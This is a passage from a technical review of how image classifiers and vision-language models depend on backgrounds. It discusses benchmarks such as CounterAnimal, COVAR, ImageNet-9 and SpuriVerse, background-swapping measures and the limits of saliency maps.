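Waterbirds consists of composite images, and the names of its two classes almost describe habitats. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to test CLIP on real photographs of animals in common and less common settings. They collected 300 to 800 photographs per species from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They then removed unclear photographs and labelled the backgrounds by hand, using labels such as snow, grass, water and sky.

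They then ran one CLIP model on all the photographs, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The resulting dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. For polar bears, the model's accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, it was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

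In the model names below, the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the squares the encoder divides an image into.

| Model | Pre-training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to make the split) | LAION-400M, captions | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M, captions | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B, captions | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
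| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's captions | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered captions | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B, filtered captions | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet labels | 88.6% | 80.5% | 8.1 |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard photographs, including models not used to split the photographs. The drop was smaller for larger encoders and for encoders trained on carefully filtered captions. Training on five times as many captions of the same kind made almost no difference.

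Models trained on ImageNet labels generally lost less accuracy than CLIP models, which surprised Wang and colleagues because CLIP had done much better on earlier robustness tests. But the comparison is uneven because the split picks out backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly, partly by chance and partly because of tendencies that other CLIP models share. Wang and colleagues wanted a test aimed at CLIP, and they noted that the earlier tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models. The difference is also small among the best models. ConvNeXt-B and the ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B have the same accuracy on easy photographs and differ by 1.4 points on hard ones.

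*From What to How* (2025) tested whether classifiers could tell true members of an ImageNet class from images that merely contained a misleading cue. CLIP did better at this than linear classifiers, though much worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the image contained text. It seems too early to say whether training on captions makes a model more or less dependent on backgrounds than training on labels does.

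### Confusing a jaguar with a cheetah

CounterAnimal measures a drop in accuracy between two groups of pictures that can differ in more than background. A flamingo in flight has a different pose from one standing in water, and a vulture in a tree may be smaller in the picture or partly hidden.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find out which errors the background causes. Their method groups the small squares of an image into regions with similar embeddings, such as the bird, the water and the sky. It then stops the encoder from using one region at a time and measures how far the similarity to the description falls. If the similarity is s normally and s_k without region k, the importance of that region is

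importance_k = (s − s_k) ÷ Σ_j (s − s_j)

They applied this to the class that CLIP predicted and compared the important regions with automatically drawn outlines of the object. They counted an error as background-driven if these regions lay mainly outside the object. They also asked GPT-4o whether the predicted class looked similar to the correct one.

A mid-sized CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each group. They account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups. Confusion between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs, made up about 60% of the errors on the dataset.

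*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports part of this objection. Its method, OCCAM, uses a mask to isolate the object before classifying it. The gap between easy and hard photographs stayed at around 10 points for one strong CLIP model and around 6 for another, with or without OCCAM, so the background alone can't explain the gap for those models.

But the importance measure probably misses some errors that the background causes. In the duck example, the "landbird" description gets 0.14 of its similarity from the duck and 0.12 from the land. By this measure, the duck matters most and the error counts as object-driven, even though the model would have answered correctly without the land. The background matters most when two classes look alike, so many confusions between similar animals could also be background errors. To find out, one would have to measure how each region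 affects the difference between the two classes' scores.

### New backgrounds and smaller objects

Agarwal and colleagues also made COVAR, a dataset in which they could vary one thing at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 more versions of each image, with changes in size, viewpoint, position and orientation.

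The new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of the same mid-sized CLIP model by 23.8 points on average. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 points, depending on the class. Flaws in the edited images may explain some of the loss, but the share of errors driven by the background also rose, to 15.6%.

The researchers tested 18 models of the CLIP and SigLIP families, including these:

| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Accuracy, objects resized | Background-driven share of errors |
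|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-B/32, SigLIP 2 | 54.8% | 36.0% | 25.6% | 45.7% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B, high resolution | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

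Object size had the largest effect. Shrinking the object roughly halved accuracy and, for most models, about doubled the share of errors that came from the background. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much but hardly changed that share. The size result fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on the background when the object is small. Encoders that divided the image into smaller squares tended to make fewer background-driven errors, perhaps because they keep more detail of a small object.

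Larger models were more accurate, but the background caused a similar share of their remaining errors. With new backgrounds, both LAION-2B models in the table made background-driven errors on about 6.8% of all images. Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models lose less accuracy in unusual settings. The COVAR results suggest that much of this improvement may come from recognising objects better in general.

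### Abstaining when the top scores are close

A user worried about such errors might let the model abstain when its confidence is low. A common measure of confidence is the margin, the difference between the two highest scores. The user sets a threshold on the margin so that the model classifies, say, 80% of images and leaves the rest to a person.

The margin depends on whether the object matches the scene. Multiplied by 100, the duck's margin is 8 on water and 2 on land. For a landbird on water, the bird might contribute 6 towards "landbird" and the water 5 towards "waterbird". The model would then be right by a margin of only 1, so it would abstain if the threshold were 3.

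Sahoo and colleagues measured this on Waterbirds with three frozen encoders, using the species names as descriptions. The coverage gap is the share of all images that the model answers minus the share it answers in the group where it answers least often.

| Encoder | All images answered | Least-answered group | Gap, using the margin | Gap, using the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 80.3% | 67.0% | 13.3 points | 4.2 points |
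| LAION CLIP | 81.9% | 59.9% | 22.0 points | 4.0 points |
| SigLIP | 80.5% | 64.9% | 15.6 points | 6.2 points |

Using the highest score as the measure of confidence narrowed the gap because an unusual scene still matches some description fairly well. But it also raised the error rate among answered images by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

To test whether the background was responsible, they pasted each bird onto different scenes while keeping its size and position fixed. Switching between land and water backgrounds changed the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching between two scenes of the same type. The average of the two highest scores changed about equally in both cases.

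Abstaining can raise the error rate in the worst group. With "waterbird" and "landbird" as the class names, OpenAI's CLIP answered about 90% of all images and was wrong on 57.2% of the worst-group images it answered. When it answered about 70% of all images, that error rate rose to 60.8%. The model chooses the wrong class by a large margin when the scene strongly favours that class and the evidence from the bird is weak, so a stricter threshold keeps those errors and discards some correct answers.

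Results differed on NICO++, which has 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. The margin produced smaller gaps of 6.1 to 9.6 points. Switching to the highest score changed these gaps by +0.3 to −4.3 points and raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For OpenAI's CLIP, adding random noise to the margin worked at least as well. A likely reason for the difference is that the Waterbirds classes are tied to opposite habitats, while grass or dim light doesn't consistently favour one of 60 objects over its closest alternative. Neither confidence measure is therefore a general solution.

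### Models that answer questions about images

Many newer systems connect an image encoder to a language model so that users can ask about an image in ordinary words. These systems can inherit the encoder's reliance on background cues, and the language model adds its own associations between things that occur together. Wang and colleagues tested two early systems on CounterAnimal with 20 possible answers per photograph. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 40.1% to 30.1%.

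*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for misleading cues in a model's mistakes. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions from existing benchmarks incorrectly. The researchers asked it which of these errors a misleading cue could explain, and people checked its suggestions and accepted 194. For each accepted error, the researchers used an image generator to make ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

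This left 124 patterns, each with one original image and ten generated ones. In one example, a model labels a person as wet because there is a lake nearby. Only some of the patterns concern backgrounds. In the largest category (37%), the model makes errors because the most eye-catching thing in the picture distracts it. Another 33% involve objects that usually appear together.

On the original images, all 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best models scored 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is expected, because the researchers had selected questions it got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative, although questions that one model gets wrong are often hard for others too. On the generated images, accuracy ranged from 23% to 51%.

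Fine-tuning on generated images helped with patterns that the models hadn't seen in fine-tuning, but made them worse at ordinary questions:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original images, unseen patterns | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading and ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% |
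| Llama-3.2-11B, none | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, misleading and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general ability to look past the most obvious cue. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was wrong in all the misleading images and is usually right in ordinary ones. The drop on ordinary questions fits this explanation. Mixing in ordinary images reduced the drop but didn't remove it, so the models had at best partly learned when to rely on the cue.

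### Newer models

Newer models still make context errors. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions about whether an object was present and changed only the object named in each. For a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle, which was present, rather than a bat. For a farm scene with a cow, they asked about a sheep, which was absent, rather than a truck. GPT-5's F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 100 to 61, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 98 to 58.

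These questions have the same weakness as CounterAnimal, because a model that reports a sheep may have mistaken the cow for one. In a larger set of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 79 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80. Objects that don't fit a scene may also be smaller, but GPT-5 found only 84% of the large ones that were present, compared with 94% on an ordinary benchmark, so size doesn't explain the whole difference. However, GPT-5 had helped choose these objects by judging, from a list of the other things in the image, that they were unlikely to be there.

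*Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested models on images in which a different object replaced the one in the question, so the right answer was always no. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered yes 63% of the time. Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights answered yes 27%, 34% and 35% of the time, so larger models did no better. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) found that a LLaVA model named 62% of objects correctly in full scenes and 71% with the background removed.

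A high rate of yes answers can also come from a model that says yes to almost anything. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, controlled for this. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. They then asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph, and computed

reliance = error rate for the erased object − error rate for the unrelated object

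Among 18 open models, those that relied more on backgrounds tended to report absent objects more often when the scene suggested them. The test used 558 questions about unedited photographs. The rank correlation was 0.78, and 0.77 after accounting for the tendency to answer yes. On another benchmark, made of web images chosen to cause such errors, the tendency to answer yes predicted the errors better than background reliance did.

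Ordinary accuracy poorly predicted this weakness. Mohammad and Younis ranked the 18 models by their errors on questions about random objects, and again by how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.15.

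## Measuring reliance by changing the background

One can test whether the background affects a prediction by keeping the object fixed, changing the scene behind it and checking whether the prediction changes. If a classifier labels a gull "bird" on a lake and "vehicle" on a road, and the gull's pixels are identical in both images, the background caused the difference. Comparing groups of natural photographs, as CounterAnimal does, can't show that the background is the cause, because the groups also differ in other ways.

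If f(o, s) is the class a model predicts for object o in scene s, the simplest measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = (number of objects with f(o, s) ≠ f(o, s′)) ÷ (number of objects)

A researcher who knows the correct labels can also compare the model's accuracy on the two sets of images.

### Keeping everything else the same

Pasting an object onto a new background changes more than the scene. The object has rough edges and may carry a thin border of its old background, and a classifier may react to these flaws. The usual control is to compare two pasted images instead of a pasted image and an original. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, added a stricter control by pasting each object back onto its own photograph, and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such images changed by more than eight. Of 20 classifiers,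 18 passed on one set of photographs and 14 on another, so pasting alone can noticeably affect accuracy.

Removing an object also leaves traces. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) studies systems that tell individual jaguars apart. Blacking out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped hole, which still contains information about the animal's pose and the framing of the picture, so the paper fills the hole with generated background. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues avoided generated backgrounds because a generator might have learned, for example, that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect.

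The object also has to stay the same size, because Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on the background when the object is small. Li scaled every object so that its longer side spanned 134 pixels of the image's 224-pixel side.

Implausible scenes are harder to control for because the classifier might fail simply because the image is strange. A truck on the sea, for example, is unlike anything in most training sets, so it might be misclassified even if the classifier doesn't associate the sea with another class. But common combinations can be difficult too. Li tested eight kinds of object on eight kinds of background, and accuracy fell most for airplanes in front of buildings, where it was 51 points lower than on plain grey. Buildings appear in 37% of the airplane photographs in COCO, the collection Li used. Accuracy for trucks on the sea fell by 21 points, although the sea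 appears in only 2% of COCO's truck photographs.

### ImageNet-9

The standard test of this kind is ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues built from ImageNet photographs. They grouped ImageNet's detailed categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They then made seven altered versions of the dataset, using either ImageNet's rectangles around the objects or a program that traces their outlines.

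| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle covered with copies of the background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class |
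| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in a fixed list |

The main measure is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Both versions contain pasted objects, so errors due to pasting should roughly cancel. In Mixed-Rand, about one background in nine still comes from the object's own class by chance. The difference in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds is therefore about 9/8 of the accuracy gap between the two versions.

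Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet and five trained only on the nine classes, using every suitable ImageNet image, or about four times as many as in ImageNet-9 itself. The gap was 6 to 14 points for the first group and 13 to 22 points for the second. The table shows some of these networks:

| Network | Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap | Only-BG-T |
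|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, small | ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 15.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 43.6% |

The ImageNet and nine-class ResNet-50 networks are about equally accurate on random backgrounds. The difference between their gaps comes almost entirely from Mixed-Same, where the nine-class network gets more help from the matching background and is 7.6 points more accurate. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean better performance in unfamiliar places.

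The backgrounds alone contain a lot of information about the class. Networks trained on images without the object correctly classified about 40% to 50% of both similar test images and the originals, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on ordinary images of the nine classes scored 41% to 46% on Only-BG-T, so they had also learned to use this information. ImageNet-trained networks scored 12% to 21% on the same test set.

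Some of that accuracy may come from the gap left by the object. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on the background-only images. Xiao and colleagues think it used the size of the missing rectangle, which is a clue to the object's size. The fair baseline for these tests is therefore probably somewhat above 11%.

### An unexplained difference

Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why networks trained on all of ImageNet relied less on backgrounds. One possibility was that ImageNet's 1,000 detailed categories force a network to rely on the object, because different dog breeds appear in similar places. To test this, they trained networks on the same images, grouped into 9 to 144 classes. The most detailed labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3.

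The gap barely changed with the amount of training data, even though the largest subset was 16 times the size of the smallest. Training the network to resist small deliberate changes to its input didn't help much either. Narrowing the gap may require images from the rest of ImageNet, or more images of the nine classes than ImageNet contains.

Training on Mixed-Rand removed the gap. A ResNet-50 trained on it scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, while one trained on the same number of original images scored 73.8% and 53.6%. But the first network classified only 73.2% of the original test images correctly, compared with 86.0% for the second. Part of this loss presumably comes from no longer using helpful backgrounds, and part may come from training on pasted images.

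### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

Because a random background may not mislead the classifier, Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading ones. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. The worst insect background, for example, made a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Most insect backgrounds had a much smaller effect, but for about two-thirds of the objects, at least one insect background could mislead the network.

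The 87.5% figure depends on the number of backgrounds in the search. If each background independently misled the classifier on 1% of objects, a search through 207 backgrounds would find a misleading one for 87.5% of objects, since 1 − 0.99²⁰⁷ ≈ 0.875. The figure shows that the classifier rarely gets an object right on every background, but it doesn't estimate how often a classifier will fail in ordinary use.

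A search can also find chance results that depend on one photograph or one network. To test how much of the difficulty carries over to other images and models, Li looked for a fixed rule that gives each of the eight kinds of object its own kind of background. Li used half of a set of 40 ImageNet classifiers to pick the hardest of the 40,320 possible rules, then tested that rule on the other half with new photographs. Among the 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check, accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random rules.

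Li also matched individual objects with individual backgrounds to make the first set of images as hard as possible. On new photographs, these matches lowered accuracy by 3.7 points less than the rule did, so much of what an image-by-image search finds is apparently specific to the images searched. The rule is also narrow, since most of its effect came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, the rule lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

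### Images that need their background

Changing backgrounds also shows how often a classifier needs the original scene to get the right answer. Xiao and colleagues counted an image as needing its background if the classifier was right on the original and wrong on the Mixed-Rand version. A network trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background for about 35% of images. For some of these, the background alone was enough, while for others the network needed both the object and the background. The original background misled the network on only about 3% of images, which it classified correctly once the background changed.

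The 35% is probably too high, because pasting changes more than the background's class. The same kind of network scored 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so about 12 of the 32 points were lost even when the new background came from the right class. Pasting flaws may account for some of those 12 points. The rest may come from replacing the original scene with a random one from the same class that suited the object less well.

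### Do more accurate models depend less on the background?

The abstract of *Noise or Signal* reports that more accurate models tend to depend less on backgrounds. A study from the same year, *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020), appears to find the opposite. It covered the object in 31,801 ImageNet test images with a white patch and ran 32 networks on them. ResNet-18, with 74.3% accuracy on the unmodified images, still identified the hidden object 0.89% of the time. A very large ResNeXt network, with 87.4% accuracy, identified it 5.88% of the time. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time.

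Larger networks generally recognised the backgrounds that smaller ones did, plus some others. But when Sehwag and colleagues kept the object and replaced the background with white or a texture, the more accurate networks lost less accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on background-only images and tended to have smaller background gaps. The studies therefore agree on the results and appear to conflict only over what "depend" means.

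Both trends can hold because background-only accuracy measures whether a network can infer the class from the background, while the gap measures whether the background can outweigh the object. In an invented example with two classes, a weak network gets 1 point of evidence from the object. It can interpret 30% of backgrounds, each of which adds 1.5 points for the class that usually appears there. A strong network gets 4 points from the object and can interpret 50% of backgrounds, which add 2 points each.

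| Network | Background only | Matching background | Conflicting background | Gap with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 65% | 100% | 70% | 15 points |
| Strong | 75% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

When the image has no object, each network guesses on the backgrounds it can't interpret and is right half the time. The strong network scores higher because it can interpret more backgrounds. When an object is present, a conflicting background can make the weak network answer wrongly, because the background's 1.5 points outweigh the object's 1. It never misleads the strong network, but it would if the object were blurred and gave that network only 1.5 points.

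White patches placed over ImageNet's bounding boxes don't always cover every object, so a picture of several ants may still show one after masking. Sehwag and colleagues removed images with very small objects for a similar reason, and they compared all networks with ResNet-18, assuming that such errors affect every network in the same way. But a stronger network is probably better at recognising a leftover ant, so part of the rise in background-only accuracy may come from leftover objects rather than scenes.

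Li's more recent test supports the finding about conflicting backgrounds. Every classifier that passed the pasting check lost accuracy on the hardest rule, and those with the lowest ImageNet accuracy lost the most (rank correlation −0.80 on the new photographs).

The trend is less clear among newer encoders. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, list gaps of 6.0 and 5.3 points for two sizes of DINOv2, compared with 4.7 and 4.6 for a ResNet-152 and a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that pre-training doesn't necessarily make a model more robust to backgrounds. But the larger DINOv2 was right on 90.2% of Mixed-Rand images, compared with 87.4% and 87.9% for the ImageNet-trained models, and its gap is larger only because it did even better on Mixed-Same.

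The choice of comparison can also change which encoder looks best. *LeVLJEPA* reports ImageNet-9 results for linear probes on three frozen encoders, all pre-trained on the same captioned images:

| Pre-training method | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 18.7 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP's loss | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 18.1 | 11.1 |
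| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 17.2 | 11.3 |

The paper compares each altered version with the originals, and LeVLJEPA loses the least accuracy by that measure. SigLIP does slightly better on the background gap, which controls for pasting. All three gaps are in the upper part of the 6-to-14-point range that Xiao and colleagues found for ImageNet-trained networks.

Background-only tests can also give conflicting results. *Learning from Memory* (2024) compares its own encoder with iBOT, another encoder pre-trained without labels. Its encoder has a smaller gap than iBOT (7.2 points against 7.8) and lower accuracy when a black rectangle covers the object (15.8% against 17.6%), but higher accuracy when copies of the background fill the rectangle (23.7% against 20.4%). Differences of this size are too small to rank encoders by their reliance on backgrounds.

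### Moving the scene further from the object

ImageNet-9 doesn't distinguish between degrees of background mismatch, although a wolf is less out of place on a dog's lawn than in an aquarium. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less related to the object. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated background and checked the results by eye. They then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of these backgrounds, making 953,862 images, and tested 35 models.

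Their measure of distance between two classes comes from the last layer of ImageNet classifiers, which holds one list of weights per class. If u_i and u_j are the weights for classes i and j, the distance is

D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) ÷ (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

The researchers put this distance on a common scale across ten classifiers and averaged it. For each background, they then ranked all classes by distance from the original object's class. An object from a class with a low rank number is similar to the original object, and one from a class ranked near 1,000 is very different.

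All 35 models gradually became less accurate as the distance grew, with no sharp boundary between suitable and unsuitable scenes. From the 25 nearest ranks to the 25 farthest, accuracy fell by 14.5 points on average, with drops of about 9 to 19 points depending on the model.

Bersch and colleagues checked whether the distant objects were harder to recognise for other reasons. They measured 18 properties of the pasted objects, including position, size and outline, and found that all correlations with distance were between −0.027 and 0.027. They then adjusted for position, size, and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out. This reduced the average decline to 9.9 points, but the decline remained clear in every model. About a third of the original effect may therefore reflect which objects happened to be far from which scenes. In a further sample of 30,000 images, adjusting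 for visible differences in colour and brightness along the pasted edges barely changed the result.

Eight of the ten classifiers used to measure distance were also among the 35 tested, so the test could be circular. But accuracy also fell by 13.3 points in models from unrelated families, and by 12.0 points when the distances came from linear probes on three other pre-trained encoders.

Average accuracy fell and then rose again when distance was based instead on the similarity of example images, CLIP's embeddings of the class names, or WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The decline is therefore specific to distances based on how classifiers separate the classes, and might not appear with distances that people would choose.

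A likely reason is that the scene adds its own contribution to each class score. If the features of a lake scene point in roughly the direction of the weights for "duck", they add a lot to the score of any class with similar weights, such as "goose", and little to the score of "piano". As D grows, the scene then adds less to the score of the object's class but the same amount to the score of "duck". On this account, some of the decline comes from the loss of the scene's support for the object's class.

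Contrary to the average trend, accuracy tended to rise with distance on 76 of the 260 backgrounds. It usually fell on natural scenes, but more often rose on roads, rooms and other human settings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that human settings contain a wider range of objects, so fewer seem out of place, but they haven't tested this. They also can't fully separate the effect of a scene's meaning from that of simple visual compatibility, such as whether the lighting suits the object.

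### What the different measures can show

Background-only accuracy shows that a model can extract information about the class from the scene, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher removes the object. When Bersch and colleagues replaced the object with generated background, six representative models correctly classified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. This is more than twice the best result Sehwag and colleagues reported with white patches. Both studies used ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the models and the selection of scenes differed, so the white patches may explain only part of the difference. Even a high score doesn't show that a model uses the scene when the object is clearly visible.

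The background gap tests the scene's influence when the object is present, but it lets corrected mistakes offset new ones. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 objects on matching backgrounds. On random backgrounds, it gets 120 of those 900 wrong. Of the other 100, it gets 70 right and gives a different wrong answer for 20. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, a gap of 5 points, but its prediction changes for 210 objects, a flip rate of 21%.

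A flip rate counts all of these changes, including those unrelated to the meaning of the scene. Swapping one lake for another would change some answers, because the background details and the pasting differ. A fair test subtracts the flip rate for swaps between scenes of the same type, much as Sahoo and colleagues compared land-to-water swaps with swaps within each type.

The flip rate can also miss an effect completely. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, note that a cue can strongly affect a decision without changing the predicted class, so they measure the change in the score of that class instead:

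effect of the cue = score with the cue − score without it

Suppose a background adds 2 points to the score of the correct bird class. Removing it won't change the classifier's answer if that class was leading by 5 points, but will if the bird is blurred and its class was leading by only 1. Measuring the change in score therefore reveals reliance on the background that counting changed answers on clear photographs would miss, though scores from different models aren't on a common scale.

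Worst-group accuracy is closest to what many users care about, but a low value doesn't identify the cause, because the objects in the worst group may be hard to recognise against any background. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues could attribute most of the errors to the background only after testing the same birds on a grey background. Worst-group accuracy also requires background labels, and a model that scores highly may still depend on an unlabelled cue.

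Fine-tuning can look good or bad depending on the test. For the two Waterbirds classes, Aniraj and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% with a frozen DINOv2 encoder and 95.8% after fine-tuning. When the task was to name 200 bird species, fine-tuning raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.2% to 91.6%, but lowered it from 76.6% to 68.4% on images with misleading backgrounds. One possible reason is that 5% of the Waterbirds training images show a bird on the wrong background, so the model has some examples to learn from, while the ordinary species photographs contain few.

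## Finding background cues that nobody has labelled

Swapping backgrounds only tests a cue that someone has already thought of. A researcher might well compare birds on land with birds on water, but few people would guess that graffiti can make a classifier predict "freight car". Several methods therefore search a trained model for cues without needing a list of cues to test. They return candidates, such as regions of an image, internal features or edited pictures, but only some of the methods test whether predictions depend on those candidates.

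### Attribution maps

An attribution map, or heatmap, shows how important each part of an image is to a prediction. It needs an image, a classifier and a class. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the class score S, which is how fast the score changes with each pixel:

importance of pixel i = ∂S/∂x_i

GradCAM, a popular alternative, does the same with features in a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map. If a classifier recognises a gull and the map is brightest over the lake, the classifier may be relying on the water.

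Maps have revealed cues that nobody was looking for. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The paper's method computes maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones, so a person only has to check a few groups instead of every map. This suits a tag with a fixed place and shape, but lakes vary in both, so maps that highlight them would probably be harder to group.

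A map can also look convincing without depending on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, stayed almost the same and resembled the output of an edge detector. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's result depends on the images. Guided BackProp passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

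In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether saliency maps help users detect a misleading cue they don't already know about. They used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, and linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then compared models that relied on the cue with models that ignored it.

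The maps highlighted the tag both in models that depended on it and in models that ignored it. For the dog photographs, the researchers scored how similar each gradient map was to an ideal map showing only the tag, with a maximum score of 1. The average was 0.71 for models that used the tag and 0.76 for models that didn't. No type of map reliably revealed the blurred background.

In the same study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For classifiers that depended on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 with no explanation. Among people who hadn't been warned about possible cues, each of three kinds of explanation lowered it only to 3. Among people who had been warned, only a method that measures sensitivity to a concept named in advance lowered it to 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to evaluate explanation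 methods on unknown cues and argues that some may work.

### Features that people labelled on ImageNet

Two projects from the early 2020s had people label a classifier's features instead of its individual predictions. The same feature responds to many photographs, so a person can judge it from a few examples.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because features in such networks are easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they chose the five features (numbers in the embedding) that contributed most to the class score. Five crowd workers then judged whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background, using the photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of those photographs, and versions altered to strengthen the feature.

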